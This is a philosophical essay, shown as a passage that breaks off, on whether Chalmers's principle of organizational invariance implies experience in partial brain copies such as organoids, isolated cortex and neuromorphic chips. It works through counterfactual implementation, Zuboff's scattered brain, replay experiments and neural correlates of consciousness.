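# Organizational Invariance and Systems That Duplicate Only Part of a Brain

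## What is a brain's causal organization, and when does another system share it?

The principle of organizational invariance is, roughly, the thesis that a system's conscious experiences depend on how its parts affect one another, and that what the parts are made of matters only through those effects. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the standard version in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). If the principle is true, a silicon copy of someone's brain that preserved all the relevant effects of the neurons on one another would have the same experiences as that person.

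Nobody has built such a copy, but researchers do build systems that match a brain in part. A cerebral organoid is a three-dimensional tissue that grows from stem cells and develops some features of a brain region. A partial brain emulation is a simulation meant to reproduce a brain's neurons and connections, but with some of the brain left out. A neuromorphic system is hardware with circuits designed to behave like networks of spiking neurons. To apply the principle to any of these systems, we first need to know what "the same organization" means, which Chalmers defines fairly precisely.

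The usual definition of "experience" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who proposed that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. The neuroscientist Anil Seth adopts this as a baseline in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* and adds that the "feeling" involved need not be emotional. By this definition, a bat is probably conscious and a stone probably isn't. Intelligence differs from experience because it concerns what a system can do.

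### Components, states and dependencies

Chalmers specifies a functional organization by the number of abstract components, the number of possible states of each component, and a set of dependency relations. These relations fix how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on the component states. The specification includes nothing else, so a component could be a neuron, a chip or a person with a telephone.

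For example, a system might have three cells, A, B and C, each either firing or silent, and one input line. A fires at the next step if the input is on now. B fires next if A is firing now and C is silent. C fires next if B is firing now. These rules specify a complete organization, with outputs left out for simplicity. The cells have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 overall states and the input can be on or off, so the rules determine the cells' next state in 16 situations. Three relays connected so that they follow these rules would have the same organization as three neurons that follow them.

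In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (written in 1993, published in 2012), Chalmers calls this pattern of interaction a system's causal topology, or causal organization. He defines an organizational invariant as a property that survives every change that preserves the pattern. Such changes can include moving the system, stretching it, replacing a neuron with a chip that has the same input-output behaviour, or replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one. Most properties do not survive all such changes. An aeroplane can keep its causal topology when it is moved to the ground, but it is no longer flying. If someone gradually replaces a stomach's parts with metal ones while preserving the causal pattern, at some point the stomach stops breaking down food and so no longer digests. Chalmers claims that experience, unlike flying and digestion, is an organizational invariant.

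### When a physical system implements a description

Chalmers describes causal organization formally with a combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA. Its overall state is a list $[S^1, S^2, \dots, S^n]$ with one entry per component, and each entry can take a finite number of values. Inputs and outputs can also be lists. A rule for each entry determines its new value from the whole old list and the inputs, though often only a few neighbouring entries affect the result.

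A CSA is an abstract object, so something has to connect it to lumps of matter. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, gives conditions for when a physical system implements one:

- The system divides into parts, one for each entry in the list, and each part occupies its own physical region.
- There is a mapping from the physical states of each part to the values of the corresponding entry, with similar mappings for inputs and outputs.
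- For every transition $(I, S) \to (S', O)$ in the automaton's rules, if the system is in a physical state that maps to $S$ and receives an input that maps to $I$, this causes it to enter a state that maps to $S'$ and to produce an output that maps to $O$.

The last condition applies to every transition, including those that never occur, so the transitions must hold counterfactually. If the three cells start silent and the input stays off, they remain silent. Only one of the 16 transitions then occurs, and three pebbles on a table would match that history. But the pebbles do not implement the automaton, because the first pebble would not have started "firing" if the input had come on.

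Chalmers insists on this because the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. Putnam considered automata with no inputs and a single unstructured label for each overall state. A rock passes through different total physical states between 12:00 and 12:07. If we label its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and the others "B", the rock has run through the sequence ABABABA. If Putnam were right, and implementing the right automaton were enough for experience, the rock would have experience. Chalmers replies that the rock matches only one run of the automaton, and might not have matched even that if conditions around it had been slightly different.

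Chalmers shows that the counterfactual requirement is not enough by itself. If an object has a clock (a part that steps reliably through a sequence) and a dial (a part that stays in whatever position it starts in), some labelling of its states makes it satisfy all the counterfactuals of any such inputless automaton. Adding inputs and outputs does not fully solve the problem. A device that always outputs zero, if it has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, still counts as implementing a machine that tests numbers for primality and then outputs zero whatever the result.

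This is why the CSA has components in separate regions. The components must be able to vary independently, and the rules must hold for every combination of their states. A CSA with 1,000 components and ten possible states for each places at least $10^{1000}$ conditions on how the system changes, and very few physical systems will meet them. Chalmers admits that some cheating implementations remain logically possible, but they have to grow at every step. One with three components would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times its original size after 100 steps.

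Chalmers considers brains that receive no input, such as those of people who are blind, deaf and paralysed but plainly still have minds. He offers two ways to handle this case. The first is to move the automaton's boundary inward. Such a person's visual cortex would still respond if stimulated, so the relevant automaton has inputs that merely fail to arrive. The second is to argue that a CSA without inputs still has enough internal structure that a rock would not implement it. This answer is shakier because, unlike the first, it depends on automata without inputs, and Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite CSAs of this kind have trivial implementations much like those they were supposed to exclude.

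Chalmers credits the philosopher Tim Maudlin with a deeper worry about counterfactuals. If someone blocks a connection in an inactive part of a system, and that connection would have mattered only if things had gone differently, the system's activity stays the same but its organization changes. Maudlin thinks the system's experience could not change as a result, and concludes that experience does not rest on computation. Chalmers says the argument needs separate treatment and does not pursue it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a taxonomy of objections to digital consciousness, still includes the complaint that computation depends on counterfactuals while consciousness does not.

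### The principle and its two conditions

The principle of organizational invariance is that if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain and in corresponding states, has qualitatively identical experiences. Chalmers calls two systems that match in this way functional isomorphs.

Grain is how finely one divides a system into parts and the parts into states, and every system has an organization at many grains. Chalmers notes that at a very coarse grain a brain has just two components, one for each hemisphere, and many things that are nothing like a brain could share that organization. So he requires a grain fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. He thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient for a brain, and that a coarser level might do. If glial cells (the non-neuronal cells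 of the brain) turn out to play a real role, they count as components too. This standard is natural for a whole person, who behaves, but it is less obvious how to apply it to a piece of tissue in a dish.

Organization, in the bare sense, covers everything a system could do, so isomorphs must also be in corresponding states at the time. Chalmers's sleeping twin might share his organization in the bare sense, but certainly does not share his experiences. A perfect copy of a brain's wiring is therefore not an isomorph of that brain if its activity doesn't match.

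The principle is a one-way conditional, so it implies nothing directly about a system that duplicates only some of a conscious system's organization. It also doesn't imply that isomorphs without neurons are possible, only that they would have the same experiences if they existed. Chalmers intends the principle as something like a law of nature. He grants that an isomorph with no experience is conceivable, and perhaps logically possible, and denies only that one could exist under the actual laws of nature. This leaves open whether experience is itself physical.

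### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers has two arguments for the principle, both thought experiments about replacing a brain bit by bit. They concern qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. He offers the arguments as reasons to find the alternatives implausible, not as proof.

Chalmers begins the fading qualia argument by supposing that a silicon isomorph of himself has no experience at all. He then imagines a series of cases between himself and the isomorph, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip that does the same local job. Experience has to disappear somewhere along the series. If it vanished all at once, a single neuron would make the difference between a rich field of experience and nothing, a kind of discontinuity that Chalmers says we find nowhere else in nature. If it faded instead, someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would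 see tepid pink at a basketball game where Chalmers would see bright red. Joe would still say that the uniforms are bright red, and so far as judgment is a matter of functioning he would judge it too, because he is functionally just like Chalmers. He would be rational, attentive and conscious, yet wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than that the chips make no difference to experience.

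The dancing qualia argument targets the possibility that the isomorph is conscious but sees blue where Chalmers sees red. Chalmers imagines a series of systems running from himself to the isomorph, each differing from the next in at most a tenth of its make-up. Red and blue are so far apart that at least one step must produce a noticeable difference in experience. The silicon version of the circuit that differs at that step is then installed in the first brain next to the neural original, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the person's experience "dance" between red and blue. Yet the organization stays the same throughout, so the person never flinches, hesitates or remarks on anything. Chalmers initially thought this argument more powerful than the fading qualia argument, but he now prefers the latter, according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia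 Argument* (2025). Mogensen answers the fading qualia argument by proposing that partway along the series it is indeterminate whether there is any experience.

Both arguments depend on holding organization fixed while the material changes. Chalmers points out that experience often fades, as when we fall asleep, and that nobody finds this paradoxical because our functioning declines along with it. Joe's case is strange only because his functioning has not declined. If components are removed instead of replaced with equivalents, functioning may decline too, so fading experience need not be strange.

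### Who rejects the principle

Some critics think the material could matter even when the organization is exactly the same. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organized like a brain, and John Searle imagined a system of water pipes. Both found it absurd that such things should be conscious. Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd for a mass of neurons to be conscious, yet it happens. Block has also objected, as Seth reports, that the replacement story begs the question. If experience depends on the material, it would change as the chips went in, and the person would not necessarily notice the change.

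Other critics doubt that the replacement could even begin. Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, cites evidence that some neurons apparently fire to clear metabolic waste, so a perfect silicon substitute would need a silicon metabolism. The philosopher Rosa Cao points to nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that diffuses freely through cell membranes and that a chip would have to detect in an unmanageable number of places. Godfrey-Smith (2023) holds more generally that nervous systems are special and that biological properties probably matter to consciousness.

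The doubts about replacement do not refute the principle, since it concerns only systems that really are isomorphs. If nitric oxide affects what neurons do, it belongs in the description of their organization, just as glial cells would. Seth and Cao cast doubt on whether anything other than living tissue could meet that description. To refute the principle, a critic has to show that something matters to experience over and above its effects on functioning. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), which defends a related conditional, likewise holds that the critic should identify the missing structure and explain why consciousness requires it.

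The objection about silicon applies to emulations and neuromorphic chips but not to organoids, which consist of living cells. A more basic problem is that none of the three is an isomorph of a brain. A copy can be partial in extent or in detail. It is partial in extent if it leaves out regions or connections, so that entries are missing from the CSA's list or no longer depend on one another as they should. It is partial in detail if it includes the components but simplifies them, giving each too few states or using cruder rules. A slice of living cortex is partial in extent but loses little detail, at least while it stays healthy. A simulation of every neuron in a brain, each reduced to "firing" or "silent", would be partial in detail instead.

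## What does organizational invariance imply about a copy of part of a brain?

A copy of part of a brain is not a functional isomorph of the whole brain, so the principle of organizational invariance does not imply that it has the whole brain's experience. But the copy may still be an isomorph of something smaller than a brain. Suppose a surgeon removes a piece of visual cortex and keeps it alive in a dish, and an engineer builds a chip that has the same fine-grained organization and is in a corresponding state. The principle implies that if the living piece has an experience, the chip has the same one.

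If the chip is an isomorph of the tissue, the tissue is also an isomorph of the chip, so it would share any experience the chip had. So if the tissue has no experience, neither does the chip. Anything we can learn about experience in an isolated piece of brain therefore applies to exact copies of it.

But the principle implies only that a copy with the same organization has the same experience as the original, if the original has any. We have to find out by other means whether the isolated piece of brain has experience. Chalmers lists "what sort of organization gives rise to experience" among the questions that remain unanswered.

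Organizational invariance doesn't imply that a system matching half of a brain's organization would have half of its experience. The principle has no scale for either matching or experience, so it can't connect the two. Identical bridges carry the same traffic and identical solar panels produce the same power, but half a bridge carries nothing, while half a panel produces about half the power. We can't infer from exact copies behaving alike which of these a brain resembles.

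Organizational invariance does not rule out experience in a partial copy of a brain, because it makes a full match sufficient for experience but not necessary. A bat's brain is not an isomorph of a human brain, yet bats are probably conscious. No two people have isomorphic brains either.

Organizational invariance also has implications for parts of a brain that are still in the head. Chalmers expects a brain to implement many different automata, depending on which part of it we consider and in how much detail. So the visual cortex of a working brain implements its own automaton, with signals from the rest of the brain as its inputs. If an isolated piece that received those same signals had an experience, the principle implies that the piece would also have had that experience in the head, alongside the person's own. Chalmers accepts that one lump of matter can support more than one mind,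 though his example is a computer running two independent AI programs. Anyone who finds the extra experiencer absurd has to deny that the isolated piece has experience, or else add a rule to the principle about which systems count.

### A four-unit example

Much of this depends on what it means for a part to receive "the same signals", and a small automaton makes that easier to see. Take four units, A, B, C and D, each of which is on (1) or off (0). At every step, A comes on if exactly one of B and D was on at the step before. B copies A's previous state, C copies B's, and D copies C's:

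$$A' = B \oplus D, \quad B' = A, \quad C' = B, \quad D' = C$$

If the whole system starts with only A on, a state we can write as 1000, it returns to that state after six steps. If we separate A and B from the rest, something has to replace the boundary input that A received from D. The table compares two choices.

| Step | Whole (ABCD) | A and B alone, input always 0 | A and B alone, replay of D's recorded values |
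|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0100 | 01 | 01 |
| 2 | 1010 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0101 | 01 | 01 |
| 4 | 0010 | 10 | 00 |
| 5 | 0001 | 01 | 00 |
| 6 | 1000 | 10 | 10 |

With the input always at 0, A and B pass a single pulse back and forth forever. Their states match those they had in the whole system for three steps, then differ at step 4, because D turned on at step 3 in the whole system and the copy has no D. A and B still respond to their inputs exactly as they did before. A slice of healthy tissue that receives no outside input is in roughly the same position.

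With D's recorded values (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) as input, the pair follows its original course exactly. But if someone switched B off at step 1, all four units in the whole system would be off and stay off, while in the replayed pair A would still come on at step 4, because the recording includes D's pulse from step 3. D was on at step 3 in the original run only because B had been on at step 1, and the recording supplies that pulse even when B is off.

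So "same organization" covers three things that can come apart:

- **Same rules:** each unit responds to its inputs as it did before.
- **Same states:** the units go through the same sequence.
- **Same feedback:** a change in the part alters what the part later receives from outside.

Silence at the boundary preserves the rules, and replay preserves the rules and the states. A live simulation of C and D, connected in both directions, would preserve all three. Forcing A and B directly into their recorded states, regardless of their inputs, would preserve only the states.

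How much of this the principle requires depends on which system originally had the experience. If the pair was itself conscious, D was outside the conscious system. A system's organization includes how its components respond to inputs, but not where the inputs come from. In that case, the replayed pair is a full isomorph of the original pair and, by the principle, has the same experience. If only the whole system was conscious, its organization included the loop through C and D. Replay breaks that loop, so the principle implies nothing about the pair.

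### Zuboff's scattered brain

Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) takes the replay of boundary inputs to its limit. A young man's body is rotting away, so his scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and use electrodes to induce the firing patterns that go with pleasant experiences. They all believe that the pattern of neural activity determines what a person experiences. One of them, Cassander, keeps asking whether each condition they give up was really inessential.

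A drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The scientists plan to run a wire from each severed neuron to its old partner. Cassander worries that the hemispheres might need to be close together. The principle supports his colleagues, since moving a system's parts or replacing one kind of link with another doesn't change its causal organization. But the plan fails because impulses would take slightly longer over the wires than they did inside the brain, which would garble the overall pattern. Radio signals have the same problem. In the four-unit example, a slower link from D would change A's rule, because A would now depend on what D was doing two steps ago.

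A scientist named Bert then suggests attaching to each hemisphere a cartridge programmed with the impulses it would have received from the other. Neither hemisphere has to wait for the other, and they can be in separate laboratories across town. This is the replayed pair again, with a recording on each side. Each hemisphere keeps its rules and goes through its usual states, but neither affects the other. So the whole brain's automaton no longer exists, and the principle doesn't support the claim that the young man is still having his whole-brain experience. Each hemisphere has whatever experience an isolated hemisphere has with those inputs, if any.

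Cassander objects here too, because the scientists are now giving up actual causal connection. His colleagues ask how the neural activity could "know" what was feeding it, and they add that a mouth connected to the brain would report the experience as before. They are right that the change makes no difference inside either hemisphere. But the experience belonged to a man with two hemispheres, and the relation between them has changed. The mouth's report would also be right only while everything followed the programme. If someone disturbed the right hemisphere, the left would still receive the old programme, and a mouth controlled by the left would still describe the old experience.

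The scientists then decide that the two halves needn't run on the same day. Ten centuries later, each neuron has its own bath, and billions of people each look after one. By then they keep the firings in the right order, though Zuboff notes that they only assume this matters. A single neuron is now the largest thing that still has its own causal organization.

The project ends when two thinkers, both named Spoilar, work out what its reasoning implies. If neurons of the same type are interchangeable, one neuron's firing can be part of two experiences at once, and a single firing of each type would be enough for every possible experience. The people standing next to the baths also have neurons in their heads that are already firing at the right moments. If these firings are enough, any experience might depend on a similarly scattered collection of firings, and nobody could trust the observations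 from which they learned about neurons.

The reply from counterfactuals stops this slippery-slope argument at Bert's cartridges. The scattered neurons reproduce one run of the young man's brain, just as Putnam's rock reproduces one run of an automaton. They do not implement the brain's automaton, because if one neuron had fired differently, the others would still have fired as they did.

### Does it matter what would have happened?

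Some neuroscientists doubt that this reply is available. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) retell Zuboff's story using extrapolated laboratory techniques. They imagine recording every action potential (the electrical pulse with which a neuron signals) in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button. Electrodes then force every neuron to repeat its recorded voltages, so the neurons fire as before but no longer make one another fire. Next, the experimenters block all the synapses, which doesn't change the firing. Finally, a surgeon removes the visual cortex, and the electrodes replay the recording in both the visual cortex and the rest of the brain.

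If the woman still sees green after all this, further cuts should make no difference, and we end up with scattered neurons that see green. Gidon and colleagues argue that many leading theories do not rule this out. One is global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely across the brain.

On Chalmers's account, the woman's brain loses its organization at the first step, because the electrodes override every neuron's inputs. The neurons still go through the same states, but they no longer respond to one another. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's repertoire of possible causes and effects, also implies that she loses consciousness at this step. Gidon and colleagues find this odd, because replaying the recorded activity of a heart's cells would still pump blood. A defender of the principle can answer that pumping,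 like digestion, is not an organizational invariant, because it depends on the muscle moving, whatever makes it move. But this answer assumes the principle, so it will only satisfy people who already accept it.

The role of counterfactuals is harder to defend when nobody cuts a link that was in use. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop used Chalmers's fading qualia argument against him. Suppose we replace the components of a silicon brain, one at a time, with dummies that step through the states the originals would have passed through. The brain's activity never changes, so it seems that its experience shouldn't fade either, even though the final system can only run through a fixed sequence of states. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, a talk that defends computational explanations against Bishop, summarizes his objection that if counterfactuals matter to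 experience, two states could differ only in their counterfactual properties and yet feel different. Bishop thinks no physicalist can accept that.

Chalmers replies that the dummies would gradually destroy the system's beliefs, so the fading qualia argument, which relies on beliefs staying the same, wouldn't apply (quoted in Mallah, *The partial brain thought experiment*, 2009). But Mallah points out that if the dummies replace only the visual areas and leave the areas that form beliefs alone, it is not clear that the beliefs would disappear.

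Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) give the sharpest version in *Does neural computation feel like something?* They simulated a network of five neurons with two input nodes. Green light turned on both nodes and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light turned on only one node and made only one fire. They recorded the green run and replayed it through a simulated voltage clamp, a device that monitors a neuron and injects current only when the voltage strays from a target. When they showed the network green light during the replay, no neuron's voltage strayed from its target, so the clamp injected nothing. The neurons affected one another as before. But the network could no longer have responded differently to red, so its computation had changed, and so had its experience, on the view they were testing. They find it paradoxical that a device could alter or abolish consciousness while doing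 nothing.

The answer depends on whether the idle clamp is part of the system. *Does neural computation feel like something?* counts it as part of the computation because it changes what the network would do with other inputs. Chalmers's definition may allow the opposite view. He requires a system in a given state to move to the right next state, however it came to be in the first one, "perhaps with some restriction ruling out extraordinary environmental circumstances". A clamp that never acts looks like such a circumstance, much as a man standing over a clock with a hammer does not change how the clock works. If so, the network keeps its organization and the paradox goes away. But Chalmers immediately adds "perhaps not", so his account doesn't settle the matter.

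The case of fragments doesn't depend on whether unused connections matter to experience. The recordings that feed Zuboff's hemispheres deliver every impulse that the other half used to deliver, so the actual causes of the activity have changed, not just the possible ones. Someone who agrees with Maudlin that unused connections can't matter to experience may still think that cutting a connection that was in use matters.

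### The backup circuit

The dancing qualia argument includes a copy of part of a brain, although Chalmers introduces it for another purpose. In the main version, a silicon circuit sits beside the neural original and always receives signals from the rest of the brain, but it sends signals back only after someone flips a switch. Until then, it has the right inputs, rules and states but doesn't affect the rest of the brain. Chalmers writes that "I might as well have eaten it" for all the difference the spare circuit makes to his processing, so he thinks his experience would be the same as before the surgery.

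Whether the spare circuit has any experience of its own is a separate question from what the person experiences. By the transfer argument, the spare circuit has an experience if and only if the neural circuit does when we consider it as a system in its own right. The dancing qualia argument doesn't rule out an experience of red in the spare circuit that the person never notices. Its key premise is that people can notice large changes in their own experience, and this red would not be part of the person's experience.

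In the four-unit example, the spare circuit would be a second pair, A\* and B\*, with A\* taking its input from the real D and B\* sending its output nowhere. If someone disturbs C, the effect reaches both pairs, but a disturbance in B\* affects no other unit. Chalmers treats such a dangling circuit as irrelevant to the brain's functional organization because it does not affect the other components. The same would hold for a neuromorphic chip that received signals from a living cortex and tracked its activity perfectly without influencing it.

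Chalmers also mentions a version in which the spare circuit is not connected to the brain until the switch flips. He says this would change a few details but not the moral. One of those details matters for fragments, because an exact copy of a circuit's wiring can disrupt the brain it joins unless somebody first puts the copy into the corresponding state. For example, a spare pair whose input is always 0 will be at 10 at step 4, when the original pair is at 00. Switching it in then makes the whole system jump back to 1010, its state at step 2, so it repeats two steps.

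Chalmers says that if colour experience depends largely on a small area of visual cortex, swapping that area alone would be enough for the thought experiment. Colour experience could depend on that area without the area having the experience by itself, just as a lamp depends on its switch but the switch alone gives no light. Whether any cortical area is enough for an experience is a question for neuroscience.

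### Removing parts is different from replacing them

We can't use the fading qualia argument to work out how experience changes as a brain loses parts, because Joe functions perfectly as his original tissue is replaced, and a brain that loses neurons without replacement usually won't. Losing neurons in this way is more like falling asleep, or like two other cases Chalmers mentions: the series of animals that leads back from people to trilobites, and dogs, whose colour experience is less rich than ours and who are also worse at telling colours apart. The brain's experience could dim or shrink, or stop early on, without the strangeness of Joe's position.

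Chalmers's objection to experience vanishing at a single neuron is also weaker here. Removing one neuron could switch the rest of a damaged brain to a different pattern of activity. A large change in experience would then accompany a large change in functioning.

Mallah describes a case between removal and replacement. Parts of a brain are removed, but the remaining part receives exactly the boundary inputs it would have received in the intact brain, so it functions just as it would have there. Mallah thinks it implausible that consciousness would vanish suddenly as the remaining part got smaller, and impossible that it would stay the same, and so concludes that it must become more and more partial. For example, an intact brain might think "23 plus 45 equals 68" and note that there was no need to carry the one. A partial brain might add only the tens column and note the same thing. It would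 believe that it had added two-digit numbers, and it would have no way to discover that the units column was missing.

In the same way, a partial brain with no visual system but intact higher-order beliefs would believe that it could see. This looks like the massive error that Chalmers found implausible in Joe's case. But Chalmers makes an exception for people with blindness denial, who believe they have visual experiences when they probably have none. Their belief-forming mechanisms are impaired, and he writes that "anything goes" in such systems. The partial brain's mechanisms seem to be impaired too, since it would sincerely report red if someone held up a blue card while the recording was delivering the signals for a red one.

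This exception protects the fading qualia argument but makes it useless for partial brains, because a partial brain's belief that it sees red is then little evidence that it does. Mallah shows convincingly that the remaining part could not detect its own loss. Mallah's claim that its experience shrinks gradually is less secure, because it rests on the intuition that experience would not vanish suddenly. That intuition is weaker for a brain that is losing components than for one that keeps its organization.

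### What grain applies to a part that does not behave?

Chalmers requires a description of a system's organization to be fine-grained enough to determine its behaviour, and a piece of cortex in a dish has no behaviour in the ordinary sense. Even a description with a single state literally meets this requirement, because there is no behaviour to determine. But Chalmers points out that every physical system implements the one-state automaton, so if the piece of cortex had an experience, every rock would have the same one. He clearly doesn't intend this, so fragments need a different requirement.

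Counting the signals that leave the piece as its behaviour would still be too permissive. Chalmers does something like this for people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, since he moves the boundary inward for outputs as well as inputs. But in the four-unit example, the pair's output is the signal from B to C, and a single unit with four possible states could produce the same outputs from the same inputs without any of the interaction between parts that a combinatorial-state automaton describes.

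A better option is to use the whole brain to set the grain. We ask how finely the piece, while still in place, would have to be described for a description of the brain to determine what the person could do, and we keep that grain after the piece is removed. If the level of neurons is fine enough for a whole brain, as Chalmers thinks likely, a copy that matches the piece neuron by neuron is an isomorph. The drawback is that the grain now depends on a brain that is no longer there. Suppose two pieces of tissue are identical, but one came from a person and the other has only ever been in a dish. If either has an experience, surely both do, but this method sets a grain only for the piece that came from a person.

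The uncertainty matters little for a very detailed copy, since a copy that matches at a fine grain also matches at coarser ones. It matters more for copies that leave out detail, such as a chip with simplified neurons, which might or might not preserve everything that counts. We could at least check whether a simplified copy of a whole person still had all the same abilities, but an isolated piece of cortex has no such abilities to check.

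## Is the brain area that correlates with an experience enough to produce it?

Neuroscientists have spent decades looking for neural correlates of consciousness, which are brain systems whose states correlate with particular experiences. If one of these systems could produce its experience by itself, a copy of a small piece of cortex could have that experience too. Hardly anyone in the field expects this, but there is surprisingly little direct evidence against it.

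### What counts as a correlate

Nikos Logothetis and colleagues carried out some of the best-known work of this kind. They trained monkeys to press a different bar for each of several images, then showed a different image to each eye. People in this situation see one image for a few seconds and then the other, although the images don't change, an effect called binocular rivalry. The monkeys' bar presses indicated which image they saw, while electrodes recorded from their neurons. In the primary visual cortex (V1), where most visual information enters the cortex, many cells tuned to the unseen image kept firing. In the inferior temporal cortex, much later in visual processing, almost all the cells tuned to the seen image fired and almost none of those tuned to the unseen one did. This makes the inferior temporal cortex a much better candidate than V1 for the area that correlates with visual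 experience.

Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, uses these experiments to work out what researchers are looking for. A correlate needn't be necessary for an experience, since two different systems might each be enough for pain. Sufficiency alone is too weak a test, because the state of the whole brain is sufficient for every experience its owner has. He therefore requires a correlate to be minimally sufficient, meaning that the system's state is sufficient for the experience and the state of any proper part of it is not. He means sufficient given the actual laws of nature, and he intends organizational invariance to hold in the same sense. Owen and Guta (2019), in *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness*, defend this reading against stronger ones on which a correlate would guarantee the experience by logic alone.

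Even so, a small brain area passes this test only with support from other parts of the brain. Chalmers imagines cutting out the entire inferior temporal cortex, placing it in a jar and putting it into the state that normally accompanies some experience. He writes that "nobody (or almost nobody)" believes the experience would occur. He says the same about the intralaminar nuclei, small structures in the thalamus that some researchers have proposed as the basis of being conscious at all.

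One response is to enlarge the correlate until it is sufficient whatever happens to the rest of the brain. Chalmers calls the result the total correlate, and expects it to include processes from many regions. Researchers usually look for something smaller, the core correlate, which is sufficient only "under conditions C". Chalmers suggests that these conditions should include unusual inputs and limited brain stimulation, but not lesions or other changes to the brain's architecture.

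A brain area kept in a jar is far from meeting these conditions, so an experiment that identifies a core correlate doesn't show what that area would do in isolation.

### The face area in a bottle

Block (2007), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, makes the same argument about the fusiform face area, a region at the bottom of the temporal lobe. In binocular rivalry between a face and a house, this area becomes more active when the person sees the face. It also becomes active when people imagine faces. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* provides causal evidence, describing patients who reported that faces looked distorted when researchers electrically stimulated some of the face-selective sites in this area.

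Yet Block has never heard anyone claim that a face area "kept alive in a bottle" would have the experience of a face, "or any experience at all". He cites Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist who did much of the research on this area and argued in 2001 that perceptual experience also needs activity in areas that bind features together in space and time. Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, also doubt that anyone could create face experiences by running a current through a piece of the face area in a petri dish. They point out that an experiment comparing faces with houses can't rule out a role for activity that both experiences need.

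Block's claim is stronger than Chalmers's. Chalmers says only that the tissue would lack the corresponding experience, which leaves open whether it would have a different, perhaps much simpler one. Someone could be sure that the tissue in the bottle doesn't experience seeing a face and still be unsure whether it experiences anything.

Both claims rest on intuition, since nobody has tried the experiment and a piece of cortex couldn't report the result. The intuition may partly be a reaction to how strange the set-up is, which shouldn't count for much. A whole brain in a jar would look strange too, and Chalmers dismisses the same reaction to Block's population of China.

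Some indirect evidence that the face area isn't enough comes from people in whom it is active when they report no face. Block describes a patient, G.K., whose brain injury left him unable to identify an object on his left when there was another on his right. When he said he saw no face on the left, his face area was almost as active as when he reported one. *Neural Reconstruction in Disorders of Consciousness* (2026) adds that faces shown too briefly for people to notice still activate the fusiform cortex. It also describes a patient diagnosed as vegetative who had face-specific activity there, but whose reports after recovery suggest no experience of faces. If the area isn't enough when most of a brain surrounds it, it is hard to see why it would be enough in a bottle.

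This evidence has two weaknesses. First, a missing report doesn't prove a missing experience. Block notes that G.K. might have had a face experience he didn't know about, or the face area might be only part of the core, or some of the background might have been missing. G.K. would have given the same report in all three cases. Second, scanners measure roughly how active an area is, while the principle of organizational invariance concerns systems in the same fine-grained state. G.K.'s face area could have been almost as active as usual while its neurons fired in a quite different pattern. These cases are therefore stronger evidence against a rough copy of the face area having the experience than against an exact copy having it.

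### What is missing, and could anyone supply it?

Klein and colleagues distinguish two roles the rest of the brain could play. It might merely activate the core, in which case activating the core in a dish by other means would be enough. Or it might work together with the core, as oxygen does with striking a match, so that the core could be fully active and still produce no experience. They think Block and Chalmers probably mean the second. Block draws a related distinction between causal and constitutive conditions. Blood flow is causally necessary for consciousness, but he finds it much more plausible that activity in the upper brainstem is part of what consciousness consists in.

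An engineer building the copy could replace a merely causal condition with anything that has the same effect on the area, but would have to include a constitutive condition in the copy.

Block cites evidence that all experience shares a single background, which involves connections between the cortex and the upper brainstem, including the thalamus. Different general anaesthetics all seem to disable connections to the thalamus. If arousal from the brainstem matters only because it changes how cortical neurons respond, it should be fairly easy to supply artificially. Chalmers mentions Allan Hobson's proposal that waking, dreaming and dreamless sleep correspond to different levels of certain brain chemicals. A technician could add those chemicals to the fluid around a piece of tissue, or adjust a chip's units to behave as if the chemicals were present. But if Block is right that the brainstem's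 activity is constitutive of experience, this would reproduce its effects on the cortex and leave out part of the conscious system.

Feedback is harder to supply. *The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States* describes it as an ingredient that most neural theories of consciousness agree on. An excised area keeps the feedback among its own neurons but loses the signals that other areas send back in response to its output. A recording can deliver those signals, but, as in the four-unit example, it can't make them depend on what the area is doing now. That requires connecting the area to working copies of the other areas, so the resulting system duplicates more than one area.

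The area also lacks consumers, the other systems that use its signals to guide memory, speech and action. Chalmers thinks a correlate may support consciousness largely because it makes information available to the rest of the brain. If so, a small lesion just downstream could abolish the experience while the area stayed just as active. No input to the area can make up for this loss, because its signals would still not reach the systems that use them. The spare silicon circuit in the dancing qualia argument also lacks consumers until someone flips the switch that connects it to the rest of the brain.

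With the right chemicals and recorded inputs, an isolated brain area could go through the same states as it did in the head. If it still lacked the experience it used to contribute to, that experience would have to depend on something outside the area: live feedback from other areas, a system that uses the area's output, or background conditions that partly constitute the experience. Theories of consciousness disagree about which of these matters, and so about how large a fragment must be to produce the experience.

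### How large a fragment would each theory require?

In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), proponents of five theories set out their own commitments. Those of recurrent processing, workspace and higher-order theories describe their views as forms of functionalism, unlike those of integrated information theory. So under these three theories, a chip could produce an experience as well as brain tissue could, provided that it performed the right functions.

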